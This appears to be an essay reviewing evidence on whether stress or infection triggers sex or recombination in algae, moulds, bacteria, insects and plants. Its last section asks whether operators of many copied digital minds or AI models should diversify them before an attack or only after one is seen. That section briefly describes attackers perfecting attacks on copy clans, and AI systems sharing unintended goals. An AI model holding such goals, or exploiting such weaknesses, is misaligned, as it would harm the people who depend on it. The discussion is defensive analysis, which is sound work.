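*Volvox carteri*, a relative of *Chlamydomonas*, is a hollow green ball up to two millimetres across. It has about 2,000 small swimming cells and, according to *Evolution of Sexes from an Ancestral Mating-Type Specification Pathway*, about 16 large reproductive cells, each of which can grow into a new ball without mating. In late summer, when its pond begins to dry out, it switches to sexual reproduction and makes dormant cells that survive the drought. Heat causes the algae to produce a hormone called the sex inducer, which triggers the switch. Reproductive cells exposed to this hormone develop into balls with eggs or sperm.

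Heat also raises the amount of reactive oxygen species in cells. These by-products of metabolism, such as superoxide and hydrogen peroxide, damage DNA and proteins, and an excess of them is called oxidative stress. *Sex as a response to oxidative stress* (Nedelcu and Michod, 2003) tested whether these molecules trigger the switch to sex. The researchers treated a female strain of algae with two compounds, one that acts on superoxide and one that removes the iron that helps hydrogen peroxide damage DNA. The compounds suppressed the switch.

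In a second paper with the same main title, Nedelcu, Marcu and Michod (2004) found that heat roughly doubled the level of reactive oxygen species and activated sex genes, including the gene for the sex inducer. Antimycin A, a poison that interferes with respiration, had the same effects without heat, and catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, reduced the genes' activity. Because the genes responded to both increases and decreases in reactive oxygen species, oxidative stress very probably helps activate them and doesn't just accompany heat.

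### Did sex begin as a way to repair DNA?

Nedelcu and Michod suggest that sex may have begun as a response to oxidative damage. A cell can repair a broken chromosome by copying the missing part from an intact one. A haploid cell usually has no second copy, but it can get one by fusing with another cell, and meiosis then lines up the two copies. *The oxidative damage initiation hypothesis for meiosis* (2013) interprets sex in *Volvox* as a way to repair DNA through meiosis before the next haploid generation. Fission yeast also has more sex when exposed to hydrogen peroxide.

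The timing of meiosis in *Volvox* fits this explanation poorly. An overheated alga's reproductive cells first divide many times to form sexual offspring, which make eggs or sperm. The fertilised egg then lies dormant, perhaps until spring, and goes through meiosis only when it germinates. A cell with a broken chromosome would have to repair it or risk dying long before then. Meiosis could therefore hardly repair the damage that triggered sex, though it might repair damage that builds up during dormancy.

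The hormone also weakens the link between damage and sex, because it spreads through the water and works at extremely low concentrations. An undamaged alga will reproduce sexually if its neighbours have released enough of it.

A simpler explanation is that oxidative stress is a reliable sign that the pond is getting hot and will soon dry out. Nedelcu and Michod's experiments are strong evidence about what triggers sex in *Volvox*, but they don't show whether the benefit is repair, a drought-proof spore or varied offspring. Sex may also have begun as repair billions of years ago and persisted in *Volvox* for other reasons.

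### A mould that can make spores either way

The haploid mould *Aspergillus nidulans* makes asexual spores on stalks and sexual spores inside round fruiting bodies. In *Fitness-associated sexual reproduction in a filamentous fungus*, Schoustra, Rundle and colleagues (2010) state that the asexual spores travel better than the sexual ones and resist stress equally well. If so, a stressed mould doesn't need sex to make a durable spore. But the two may not be equal under every kind of stress, since other tests found that the sexual spores survived heat slightly better and ultraviolet light much better.

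Schoustra and colleagues grew 53 genotypes in three environments. Different genotypes did best in different environments, so the researchers could compare the same genotype where it was fit and where it was unfit, without having to breed good and bad strains. Genotypes put relatively more into sex in the environments where their fitness was lower.

This design rules out two other explanations. A genotype's general tendency to have sex can't explain why it has more sex in one environment than in another, and an environment that induced sex in every mould should affect the genotypes that thrive there as much as those that struggle. This is essentially the test that Otto proposed, and it remains the best evidence that a microbe has more sex when its genes are badly suited to its surroundings. But it has the same weakness as Otto's test, because badly adapted moulds probably also grow slowly.

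Seudre, Namias and colleagues (2018) note in *Why outcross?* that Schoustra and colleagues grew each genotype of *A. nidulans* alone. This mould can fertilise itself by fusing two nuclei from the same haploid individual. The nuclei are identical, so the offspring are too, apart from new mutations. Selfing *C. elegans* can reshuffle any remaining differences between their two sets of chromosomes, but a selfing haploid has no such differences. The moulds had more sex when they were doing badly, but in this experiment it could not have given them varied offspring. Schoustra and colleagues suggested that in nature, where other strains are within reach, nuclei tend to fuse with genetically different ones.

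Selfing may have benefits of its own. López-Villavicencio, Debets and colleagues (2013), in *Deleterious effects of recombination and possible nonrecombinatorial advantages of sex*, found that matings within a clonal lineage helped the mould, probably by eliminating mutations. This could happen because the mould starts more sexual offspring than it can finish and the defective ones fail early. Matings between different strains could be strongly harmful in the short term.

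Sex can also rid a mould's offspring of viruses. *Factors affecting the spread of double-stranded RNA viruses in Aspergillus nidulans* reports that viruses passed into the mould's asexual spores but not into its sexual ones. An infected mould could therefore benefit from sex even with itself, much as *Daphnia* infected with *Octosporea* might escape the parasite through their sons. But the viruses had no measurable effect on the mould's fitness, so the benefit may be small. The result also does not show that infection makes the mould have more sex.

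### Mating with others under fungicide

Seudre and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether sex under stress is useful because it produces varied offspring or for some other reason. They reasoned that if stressed moulds have sex to repair their DNA, selfing should work as well as mating with another strain, and stress should not change the proportion of each. If the benefit is varied offspring, stressed moulds should mate with other strains more often.

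Researchers mixed equal numbers of spores from a yellow strain and one of five green strains and spread them on plates with or without a mild dose of fungicide. After 15 days they collected fruiting bodies and grew the spores from them. If both yellow and green colonies appeared, the two strains had mated.

In two of the five pairings, about 15% of the fruiting bodies on ordinary plates came from mating between the strains. With fungicide, the share rose to 65% in one pairing and 90% in the other. In the remaining three pairings, it stayed below 2% with or without fungicide.

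The increases are very large, and a need for repair or tough spores doesn't explain them. But the strains in the two responsive pairings were very close relatives. The yellow strain and one of its two partners both descend from the other partner. The three differ mainly in mutations from laboratory work and hundreds of generations of cloning, so mating could not produce much variety. The strains that could have provided more variety hardly mated. The fungicide may also have changed how often threads of the two strains met and fused.

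Seudre and colleagues then compared the offspring's fitness, measured by colony growth. On ordinary plates, selfed offspring grew better. On fungicide, offspring of two strains grew better in only one pairing. *When growth becomes risky* correctly cites this result as showing that recombinant offspring can do better under stress, but one pairing is a narrow basis for a general claim. Growth is also only one part of fitness. In *Asexual reproduction and growth rate*, Anderson, Nieuwenhuis and Johannesson (2018) found that growth and asexual spore production were independent traits in another mould, *Neurospora crassa*.

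The fungicide slowed all the strains about equally, so this experiment also can't show whether less fit genotypes mate more than fitter ones. Badham's undergraduate project at the University of Ottawa, *Condition-dependent sex in Aspergillus nidulans*, addressed that question by pairing 32 strains with a common tester strain and measuring each strain's fitness as its share of the nuclei in the mixture. The fitted line predicts that 42% of the sexual spores come from mating between strains when the focal strain has 20% of the nuclei, and 12% when it has 80%.

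This relation was statistically significant (P = 0.008), but fitness accounted for only about 9% of the variation. The relation was not significant when Badham counted fruiting bodies instead of spores (P = 0.77). Some of the relation may also arise automatically, because a strain with few nuclei in the mixture has more foreign nuclei around it to fuse with.

The mould provides good evidence that poor condition leads to more sex, some evidence that it leads to more mating with others, and weaker evidence that the offspring are better off.

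### Antibiotics and foreign DNA

*Streptococcus pneumoniae*, or pneumococcus, is a bacterium that often lives harmlessly in the nose and throat but can cause pneumonia. Under some conditions it becomes competent, meaning it can take up DNA from its surroundings and build it into its own chromosome. In 2006 Marc Prudhomme and colleagues reported that two classes of antibiotic, fluoroquinolones and aminoglycosides, induced competence in pneumococci, as did mitomycin C, a chemical that damages DNA.

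This process, called transformation, differs from sex. The cell receives DNA from a donor that is often dead, and gives none in return. It usually replaces only small stretches of its chromosome, whereas a sexual offspring gets half its genes from each parent. The cell also doesn't reproduce during transformation, so no resources go to producing males. But like sex, transformation can combine helpful mutations from different lineages or replace a harmful one.

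Pneumococci coordinate competence with a small protein signal that they release into the water around them. Once enough of it has built up, it activates the genes for competence, which increase production of the signal further. Antibiotics can set this off in different ways:

- Fluoroquinolones stall the machinery that copies the chromosome. New rounds of copying keep starting, so the cell accumulates extra copies of the genes near the starting point, and *Molecular mechanisms and applications of natural transformation in bacteria*, a 2025 review, explains that these include the genes that control competence.
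- Some other antibiotics stop cells from separating after they divide. According to *Antibiotic-Induced Cell Chaining Triggers Pneumococcal Competence by Reshaping Quorum Sensing*, this triggers competence by changing how the signal reaches the cells.

These could be evolved responses to danger or side effects of how the drugs disrupt the cell. Not all antibiotics have this effect. *Genetic and functional characterization of the natural transformation system in Streptococcus constellatus*, a 2026 study of a related species, reports that low doses of ampicillin and erythromycin increased transformation. Chloramphenicol activated a competence gene without increasing transformation, and most of the other antibiotics tested did neither.

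Prudhomme, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Pneumococcal competence is a populational health sensor*, found that stress makes scattered cells competent at random, and that once enough cells are competent, they spread competence through the population. A healthy cell can therefore start taking up DNA because its neighbours are stressed, much as an undamaged *Volvox* can respond to its neighbours' hormone.

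### Variety, repair or food

Biologists disagree about why bacteria take up DNA. The DNA might supply useful genes, help repair the chromosome, or serve as food, since it contains nitrogen and phosphorus and its building blocks take a lot of energy to make. Rosemary Redfield, who simulated bacteria taking up DNA from dead cells, has long argued that food is the main benefit and that new gene combinations are mostly a side effect.

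Food seems a poor explanation for why pneumococcus takes up DNA, because its competent cells make proteins that protect the incoming strand from being digested. The food explanation is stronger for *Haemophilus influenzae*, a bacterium that becomes competent when it is short of the building blocks of DNA.

The evidence for repair has become stronger. Many bacteria have a system that activates repair genes when DNA is damaged, but pneumococcus lacks one. In the 2006 study, mitomycin C activated the repair gene *recA* only if the cells became competent, which suggests that competence replaces the missing system.

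A 2024 study, *Competence induction of homologous recombination genes protects pneumococcal cells from genotoxic stress*, examined *recA* and *radA*, two genes that become more active during competence. When the researchers prevented the increase in *radA*, cells still took up and used foreign DNA about as well as before, but they were less able to survive a DNA-damaging chemical. This suggests that competence does more than help cells acquire genes. The cells could be repairing one copy of their own chromosome from another, so the result does not show that they use foreign DNA for repair.

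Genetic variety can matter a great deal when the right DNA is available. Transformation is largely responsible for the rapid spread of antibiotic resistance in pneumococcus. But a resistance gene can help an exposed cell only if a resistant cell has recently released DNA nearby, whereas active repair genes help regardless of what is in the water. Repair is therefore the more dependable immediate benefit, although a rare resistance gene may have a larger effect on which lineages survive.

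An experiment could separate the benefits of DNA uptake by exposing competent cells to an antibiotic in water with no DNA, with DNA from their own clone, or with DNA from resistant cells. If the clone's own DNA improved survival, the cells would be using it for repair or as food. Testing mutants that can take up DNA but not insert it into their chromosome would show which, because they could still use it as food but not for repair.

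## Recombination after infection in fruit flies and plants

Infected fruit flies have slightly more recombinant offspring than healthy ones, and infected plants recombine more in their leaf cells. The evidence that the effect in plants reaches the seeds is mixed. Some biologists interpret both responses as ways of diversifying offspring when parasites attack, but none of these experiments shows that extra recombination makes offspring more resistant.

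Fruit flies always reproduce sexually, so they can't switch to sex when they fall ill, but they could recombine their genes more. The abandon-ship mechanism gives little reason to expect this, because it doesn't favour conditional recombination in diploids. Zilio, Moesch and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of parasite infection on the recombination rate of the mosquito*, suggest a different reason to expect it, which is that offspring likely to catch their mother's parasite may resist it better if they differ from her genetically.

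### Counting recombinant flies

In *Fruit flies diversify their offspring in response to parasite infection*, Singh, Criscoe and colleagues (2015) used flies with the mutations *ebony*, which darkens the body, and *rough*, which disorders the surface of the eyes. Both genes are on chromosome 3. The females had both mutations on one copy of the chromosome and neither on the other. They mated with males that had both mutations on both copies.

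If a female passes on either copy with the stretch between the two genes intact, her offspring has both mutations or neither. If the copies have crossed over (swapped matching pieces) between the genes, the offspring can have a dark body or rough eyes but not both. About 20% of offspring normally have just one of the mutations.

The researchers infected adult females with one of two distantly related bacteria. Yong (2015), in *When Parasites Attack, Flies Diversify Their Babies' Genes*, reports that infected females produced around 15% more recombinants, which would raise their share from 20% to about 23%. Neither pricking flies with a sterile needle nor injecting them with dead bacteria had this effect.

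Parasitic wasps had a similar effect. The wasp lays an egg inside a fly larva, and the fly survives only if its immune system kills the parasite. Females that survived had more recombinant offspring than females the wasps had not attacked. Larvae aren't yet making eggs, so the effect must last through metamorphosis.

The biologist Jerry Coyne notes in *Why sex?* (2015), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, that the statistical evidence is stronger for the wasps (P = 0.0002) than for the bacteria (P = 0.03). He also notes that the experiment covered only part of one chromosome, so it can't show whether infection has the same effect on the rest of the genome.

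### More crossing over, or a different choice of eggs?

In female flies, crossing over happens four or five days before the egg is laid. In eggs laid during the first few days after an infection, it was therefore finished before the bacteria arrived. If these eggs also include more recombinants, extra crossing over can't be the reason. Singh and colleagues concluded that recombinant chromosomes had become more likely to end up in offspring, an effect called transmission distortion.

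In *Fruit flies diversify their offspring when sick*, Singh and Schlenke more cautiously write that extra crossing over is not the only cause. The timing argument also doesn't work for the wasps, which attacked long before the females began making eggs, so those females could have had more crossing over.

Nobody knew how the distortion worked. Suppose 1,000 cells are about to become eggs, and 400 of them have one crossover between *ebony* and *rough*. Each cell contains four copies of the chromosome, two from each pair member, but only one goes into the egg. A single crossover makes two of the four copies recombinant, so about 200 eggs get a recombinant copy. The share could rise from 20% to 23% in either of two ways:

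- Cells with a crossover could put a recombinant copy into the egg 57.5% of the time instead of 50%.
- About 22% of the cells without a crossover could die.

Under the second, the female would lose about 13% of her eggs, a large loss for three more recombinants in every hundred offspring. Yong quotes Todd Schlenke, one of the researchers, calling selection among the cells "the least crazy of the crazy explanations".

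The added variety is also small compared with what sex already provides. Schlenke acknowledged that the team had not tested whether the extra recombinants resisted the parasites better. A test would require exposing recombinant and non-recombinant offspring of the same mothers to the parasites, much as Auld and colleagues did with sexual and asexual *Daphnia*.

### Mosquitoes, mice and inherited bacteria

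Zilio and colleagues looked for the same response in *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever. They infected larvae with a microsporidian, let the females mate with uninfected males, and compared the DNA of 624 offspring with that of their parents. Infected mothers had more recombinant offspring for 10 of 13 pairs of DNA markers. For markers far enough apart to recombine 30% of the time, the fitted recombination rates are 34% for infected mothers and 26% for uninfected ones.

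If infection had no effect and the pairs were independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 4.6% of the time. But the pairs aren't independent, because all 13 come from six markers on one chromosome and a single crossover can count several times. The researchers also found an association between infection and recombination when they fitted a model that allowed for repeated measurements on the same mother. Zilio and colleagues did not test whether the offspring were more resistant. They mention that infection might increase recombination simply by draining the mother's energy and damaging her DNA.

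Dumont, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *No Evidence that Infection Alters Global Recombination Rate in House Mice*, counted crossovers in male mice with and without the bacterium that causes Lyme disease and found no difference. This doesn't contradict the fly result, because counting crossovers would miss a change in which chromosomes reach the offspring. Males also don't have the same opportunity for such a change, since all four products of meiosis can become sperm.

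Infection with *Wolbachia* fits the idea of a defence poorly. This bacterium lives inside insect cells and passes from mother to young through the egg. Singh's later study, *Wolbachia Infection Associated with Increased Recombination in Drosophila*, compared flies from eight wild-derived strains and found that infected flies had more recombination in one stretch of the genome but not in another. *The Intracellular Symbiont Wolbachia pipientis Enhances Recombination in a Dose-Dependent Manner* links the size of the effect to the amount of *Wolbachia*.

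The infected flies in Singh's study had more offspring than uninfected ones, so they don't seem to have been in poor condition. New gene combinations also wouldn't keep *Wolbachia* out of eggs it already inhabits. The extra recombination may therefore be a side effect of the bacterium.

Parasites can also increase recombination through natural selection over many generations. Zilio and colleagues cite experiments in which flour beetles that had evolved alongside a parasite for 11 generations recombined more than beetles kept without it. This is good evidence that parasites can favour recombination, but the increase could have evolved without any beetle responding to its own infection.

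### Blue patches on leaves

In plants, unlike in flies, a change in a body cell can sometimes reach the next generation. A plant makes its flowers late in life from the same growing tips that make its stem and leaves. If a cell in a growing tip recombines, its descendants may form a flower and pass the change to seeds. A change in a mature leaf cell is normally lost when the leaf dies.

In *Pathogen stress increases somatic recombination frequency in Arabidopsis* (2002), Lucht, Mauch-Mani and colleagues measured recombination in the body cells of *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard. The plants carried an added gene in two broken, overlapping pieces. When a cell recombines the overlapping parts, the gene works again, and a stain turns that cell and its descendants blue.

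The researchers sprayed about half of the seedlings with spores of a water mould and the rest with water. After 17 days, the plants sprayed with spores averaged 0.41 blue patches each, compared with 0.23 for those sprayed with water, a 1.8-fold increase (P < 0.01).

The plants had stopped the mould from spreading, and their own defences may have caused the increase in recombination. Two chemicals that activate those defences raised recombination 1.5- to 7-fold without any pathogen. A mutation that keeps the defences switched on raised it 4- to 5-fold.

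The extra recombination might just be DNA repair. Song and Bent (2014), in *Microbial Pathogens Trigger Host DNA Double-Strand Breaks*, found that a bacterium, a fungus and a water mould all caused breaks in plant DNA, which cells can mend by recombination. But they also found that defences involving salicylic acid, which Lucht and colleagues' chemicals imitate, reduced the damage. Breaks caused by the pathogen therefore can't explain the whole effect, though the chemicals may have made DNA repair more active.

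Lucht and colleagues speculated that such recombination could help produce new resistance genes, which often occur in clusters of similar copies. But they did not look for new resistance genes or test any offspring, and a blue patch shows only that the added gene has recombined.

### From an infected leaf to the seeds

In 2003 Igor Kovalchuk and colleagues reported that virus infection tripled recombination in tobacco, even in leaves the virus had not reached. They concluded that an infected leaf sends a signal that travels faster than the virus. To test whether the effect reached seeds, they grafted a virus-free leaf from an infected plant onto a healthy plant and collected seeds from the shoots that grew afterwards. About three times as many offspring as usual had a recombined test gene.

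Boyko, Kathiria and colleagues (2007), in *Transgenerational changes in the genome stability and methylation in pathogen-infected plants*, used the same grafting method to study the plant's own genes. They cut the offspring's DNA with an enzyme and looked for fragments of unusual size, a sign that the DNA had been rearranged.

| DNA examined | Changed fragments in 149 offspring of plants that received the signal | Changed fragments in 147 control offspring |
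|---|---|---|
| Genes resembling a known virus-resistance gene | 33 | 4 |
| A family of repeated sequences | 3 | 2 |
| Genes for part of the cell's protein-making machinery | 7 | 5 |

The changes were concentrated in the DNA where new variety might help against disease, and tests with two other enzymes gave similar results. But siblings can inherit the same rearrangement from one parent, so 33 changed fragments may represent fewer than 33 separate events. A rearrangement can destroy a resistance gene as easily as improve one, and Boyko and colleagues did not test what the changed genes did.

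Neither experiment shows whether the recombination happened during meiosis or earlier, in body cells that later formed flowers. Gratias and Geffroy (2020) looked at meiosis directly in *Deciphering the Impact of a Bacterial Infection on Meiotic Recombination in Arabidopsis*. They used plants whose pollen grains stay together in groups of four, each from a single meiosis, and glow in different colours depending on which pieces of chromosome they carry. They sprayed the leaves with a harmful bacterium, kept it off the flowers, and calculated recombination in four stretches of chromosome 5. The figures below are in centimorgans, where one centimorgan corresponds to about 1% recombinants over short distances.

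| Resistance genes in the stretch | Healthy plants | Infected plants |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 26.9 | 23.4 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| None | 8.7 | 7.4 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Gratias and Geffroy say they could have missed an increase smaller than two- or threefold, but their data could have shown a smaller increase in the stretch with 19 resistance genes. An increase as large as the one in flies would have raised that stretch's value to about 31, well outside the margin of error around the result. The main weakness is that the pollen for each stretch came from only two infected plants and two healthy ones.

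These results don't necessarily conflict with those from tobacco, because the tobacco experiments used a different plant and a virus. Crossovers in pollen also don't show whether crossing over changed in eggs, and counting crossovers would miss transmission distortion. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that any infection makes a plant cross over more.

### Do offspring inherit the tendency to recombine?

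A stressed plant might pass on DNA that has already recombined, as in the tobacco experiments, or a tendency to recombine more often. Molinier and colleagues reported the second effect in 2006. They exposed *Arabidopsis* to ultraviolet light or to a fragment of flagellin, a bacterial protein that plants recognise as a sign of attack, and found more blue patches in the untreated offspring.

The review *Small DNA Methylation, Big Player in Plant Abiotic Stress Responses and Memory* states that the effect lasted four untreated generations after treatment with either ultraviolet light or flagellin. However, Kathiria, Sidler and colleagues point out in *Tobacco Mosaic Virus Infection Results in an Increase in Recombination Frequency* (2010) that Molinier's group followed the flagellin treatment for only one generation. The evidence for a long-lasting effect therefore comes from ultraviolet light,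 not from anything resembling an infection.

Pecinka, Rosa and colleagues (2009), in *Transgenerational Stress Memory Is Not a General Response in Arabidopsis*, tried to reproduce the inherited effect with ten physical and chemical stresses, including ultraviolet light, salt and heat. Most of these stresses increased recombination in the treated plants, one by as much as 152-fold. But only four of 33 groups of untreated offspring had significantly more recombination than the controls, and four had significantly less.

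The largest inherited increase in recombination, 6.4-fold, followed a low dose of the weedkiller paraquat. When Pecinka and colleagues repeated that treatment, it increased recombination again in the treated plants but not in their offspring. They concluded that inherited effects are rare and erratic. They did not test a pathogen, so their results don't rule out an inherited effect of infection.

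Boyko and colleagues found more recombination in the offspring of plants exposed to salt, heat, cold, flooding or ultraviolet light (*Transgenerational Adaptation of Arabidopsis to Stress Requires DNA Methylation*, 2010). Their salt experiment used one of the same plant lines as Pecinka and colleagues, who had found no increase in its offspring. Murgia, Giacometti and colleagues found that recombination rose when plants lacked iron but returned to normal within two generations under ordinary conditions (*Analysis of the transgenerational iron deficiency stress memory in Arabidopsis thaliana plants*, 2015).

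Differences in growing conditions may explain the disagreement between laboratories. If so, the effect depends on details that researchers haven't identified, which would make it an unreliable way for wild plants to prepare their offspring. In 2025, *Positive-Strand RNA Viruses Induce LTR Retrotransposon Transcription and Extrachromosomal Circular DNA Generation* still described the relationship between biological stress and genome changes as an open question.

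### Offspring that resist disease

Kathiria and colleagues used the grafting method again and found an average of 3.3 recombination events per plant in the offspring of virus-exposed tobacco, compared with about 2 in controls. They also tested whether the offspring resisted disease by infecting them with the virus. Symptoms appeared later than in controls, but by day 12 the difference was no longer significant.

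A water mould that rots tobacco stems caused symptoms in 87% of the control plants, but in only 26% and 33% of the offspring from two exposed families. Bacteria also reached lower numbers in these families at some of the times tested.

New gene combinations are an unlikely explanation for this protection. Boyko and colleagues had found changed resistance-like genes in at most 22% of such offspring, whereas about 70% of the exposed families stayed free of the mould's symptoms. Random changes to resistance genes would also be unlikely to protect most of a family against a virus, a bacterium and a water mould at once.

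The offspring did have stronger general defences. When attacked, they activated a defence gene more strongly and deposited more callose, a substance that helps block pathogens. They also had a different pattern of methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that can affect which genes are active. Kathiria and colleagues report no established link between recombination and resistance. The parents may have prepared the same defences in all their offspring, which doesn't require the offspring to differ genetically.

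## Diversifying copied digital minds only after an attack is seen

Facultative sex has inspired a policy idea for digital minds (minds that run as software). Operators would make many copies of one good template and introduce variants only when attacks become apparent. This is reactive diversification, as opposed to standing diversity, in which several different templates run all the time. Several authors have discussed the risks of copying one mind many times, but nobody seems to have worked out this policy in print. The nearest evidence comes from computer security, where waiting works if the alarm is reliable and the response is faster than the attack, and from research on whether related AI models have the same weaknesses.

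### Copies with the same weakness

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, come closest to describing the problem. They point out that someone with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them to find its psychological vulnerabilities, perfect an attack, and then use it on an "entire copy clan". Attackers would have a strong motive, because taking over a population of digital minds leaves the hardware intact and gives the attacker whatever the minds produce. They also think much of the expected damage from cyberattacks could come from rare but very harmful events. The safeguards they list against tampering with minds include better cybersecurity and letting earlier saved versions of a mind veto changes to it, but not variety among copies.

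In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how a government could copy one saved emulation (a software model of a particular human brain) billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. The government could test the copies exhaustively for loyalty and replace each one after a short period of work so that its values did not drift. Shulman's concern here is values rather than attacks, but regular replacement would also undo anything an attacker had done to a copy. The fresh copy would still be open to the same attack.

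In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most wages in an economy of emulations to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one human. Most of these emulations would fear mind-theft, because a thief could enslave them, torture them or learn their secrets. An attacker could also use a stolen copy for the experiments that Bostrom and Shulman describe. Hanson's blog post *Cooperate or specialize* predicts that firms and cities will avoid relying on one clan, but the reasons it gives are nepotism and poor matches between skills and jobs.

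*Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a LessWrong discussion, applies similar reasoning to motives. If advanced AI systems are all much alike, whether the first has the goals its designers intended will largely determine whether later ones do. Unintended goals could show up in every copy at about the same time, leaving little opportunity to respond to early cases.

### Why wait?

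Every variant costs money to build, test and learn to trust. If Shulman's government tests one saved mind thoroughly, the results apply to every fresh copy. With ten templates, it would have to run the tests ten times, and nine of the templates would presumably be worse at the job than the best one.

Engineers face similar burdens when they change a computer system's configuration so that attackers' knowledge of it goes out of date, a method called moving target defence. *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (2022) divides these burdens into creating new configurations, storing them and switching to them. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains why few organisations run many variants of the same software, although the idea is old. A scheme designed for one system rarely suits another, and it is hard to make variants that are secure, fast, compatible and easy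 to check. Changes may also have to happen within seconds, faster than people can make them. AI agents could make variants more quickly and with fewer resources. Faster responses would strengthen the case for waiting until an attack is seen, but standing diversity would also take fewer resources.

Changing a system to protect it can itself do harm. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) argues that if the network changed regularly, each change would interrupt the connections of electric-vehicle chargers, as the attack does. The defence therefore changes the network only when it detects a problem.

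Another advantage of waiting is that defenders who have seen an attack know what the variants need to resist. They can test candidates against that attack before deploying any. Someone choosing ten templates in advance has to guess which differences will matter.

Standing diversity is already in place when an attack starts, so it limits the damage even if nobody notices the attack for a week. It may need some outside pressure, however, because an employer who chooses the most popular template gets the best worker and bears only part of the added risk. A successful attack on that template would hurt everyone who depends on it.

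### Schedules and alarms in computer security

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Application of Moving Target Defenses to Network Security*, compared scheduled changes with changes triggered by an alarm. They simulated a network of five services in which an attacker tried to reach a particular database. The defence replaced the virtual machine running a service with a fresh one at a new address, at set intervals, when a detector caught an attack, or both. Each step of an attack took 100 units of time. The table shows how many attacks succeeded in 1,000 runs.

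| Chance of detecting a suspicious attempt | No scheduled changes | Every 200 units | Every 100 units | Every 50 units | Every 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 616 | 399 | 181 | 40 | 0 |
| 15% | 276 | 166 | 72 | 16 | 1 |
| 25% | 166 | 69 | 38 | 8 | 1 |
| 50% | 32 | 17 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An alarm that caught half of the suspicious attempts cut successful attacks by about 95% without any scheduled changes. Changing every 20 units did at least as well without any alarm. A good alarm and a frequent schedule can therefore substitute for each other. Zhuang and colleagues expect a trade-off between putting resources into better detectors and putting them into more frequent changes, but they did not measure the resources either one needs, so the table can't show which is more efficient.

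The simulated conditions favored the alarm. The attacker tried to break into every machine from every machine already captured, which gave the detectors many chances to catch it. Only attempts outside the network's permitted routes could set off the alarm, so a patient attacker who kept to those routes would not have triggered it. The response to an alarm was also immediate. The fresh machines had the same software as the old ones, so the experiment tested moving and resetting machines rather than making them different.

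Scheduled changes can also fail if they are slower than the attacker. In *MTD-Playground* (2026), 4% to 20% of attacks succeeded when the network changed every 10 seconds, and 54% to 73% succeeded when it changed every 30 seconds.

*Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) makes a comparison closer to the choice between standing and reactive defences. It models defences against worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. In the standing defence, each computer arranges its memory at random, so each attempt to infect it has only a small probability, p, of succeeding. In the reactive defence, the computers have no protection until someone identifies the worm and distributes a filter or a patch, after which they are completely protected.

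If N computers are vulnerable and I of them are infected, the number infected grows at rate βI(N − I)/N, where β measures how fast the worm finds new victims. The standing defence replaces β with pβ for as long as the worm is active. The reactive defence leaves β unchanged until the response arrives, then reduces it to zero. Brumley and colleagues took β from two real worms. The last three rows of the table show how fast each worm grows early on, how long Brumley and colleagues assumed the response would take, and how much the worm would grow in that time if it didn't run short of victims.

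| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Computers infected | Almost 360,000 in 14 hours | About 100,000 in ten minutes |
| Time to double | 23 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Assumed time to respond | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| Growth before the response | 37-fold | 265-fold |

With these response times, the reactive defence kept nearly all the participating computers safe from both worms. It had little effect on a faster type of worm that starts with a list of every vulnerable computer. When Brumley and colleagues tested each defence separately, the standing defence did best against this faster type, but it only delayed the worm. Combining it with a reactive defence that took 30 seconds to respond worked best.

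This is good evidence that a standing defence can give a reactive one time to work. It is weaker evidence about digital minds, because neither defence closely matches the policy of diversifying copies after an attack is seen. The computers all had the same flaw and differed only in memory layout. The reactive defence gave every computer the same protection instead of making them more varied.

### A worked example

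To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company runs many copies of one template. Its staff notice an attack when it has affected 1% of the copies, and the number affected doubles every hour. If the company takes six hours to deploy resistant variants, it loses 64% of its copies, compared with 8% if it takes three hours.

The company could instead run ten templates in equal numbers. If each has a weakness that the others lack, an attack on one template can affect at most 10% of the copies. Suppose this variety reduces output by 2% a year, and each lost copy means losing a year of its output. In the six-hour case, running ten templates then saves 54% of a year's output per attack, so it breaks even if the probability of an attack in any year is 2/54, or about 3.7%. In the three-hour case it saves nothing, because the company would lose only 8% of its copies without it.

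| Time to deploy variants | Copies lost with one template | Loss prevented by ten templates | Yearly probability of attack at which ten templates break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 8% | None | Never |
| 4 hours | 16% | 6% | 33% |
| 5 hours | 32% | 22% | 9.1% |
| 6 hours | 64% | 54% | 3.7% |

If a company takes four hours to respond to an attack, waiting to diversify is cheaper unless attacks are very common, but if it takes six, diversifying in advance is cheaper unless attacks are rare. A company that doesn't know its response time to within an hour or two therefore can't be confident about which policy is cheaper.

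In general, the share of copies lost is d × 2^(T/D), up to a maximum of 100%, where d is the share affected when someone notices the attack, T is the time needed to respond and D is the time the number of affected copies takes to double. Waiting leads to smaller losses on average if the yearly probability of an attack, multiplied by the loss that diversifying in advance would prevent, is less than the yearly loss from maintaining that diversity.

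The example overstates the loss somewhat, because an attack slows as it runs out of unaffected copies. With Brumley and colleagues' growth equation, the six-hour loss is about 39% instead of 64%, and the break-even probability rises to about 7%. It also leaves out the cost of deploying variants in a hurry, a cost that favours standing diversity. *Towards Cost-Effective Moving Target Defense Against DDoS and Covert Channel Attacks* (2016) takes a similar approach to real networks, timing changes to minimise the long-run cost.

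### Do different AI models have different weaknesses?

The 10% limit depends on the ten templates having separate weaknesses. Current AI models may not be minds, but they are the best available evidence on whether this is realistic, because developers already run many copies of each one. Even models from different developers appear to share many weaknesses.

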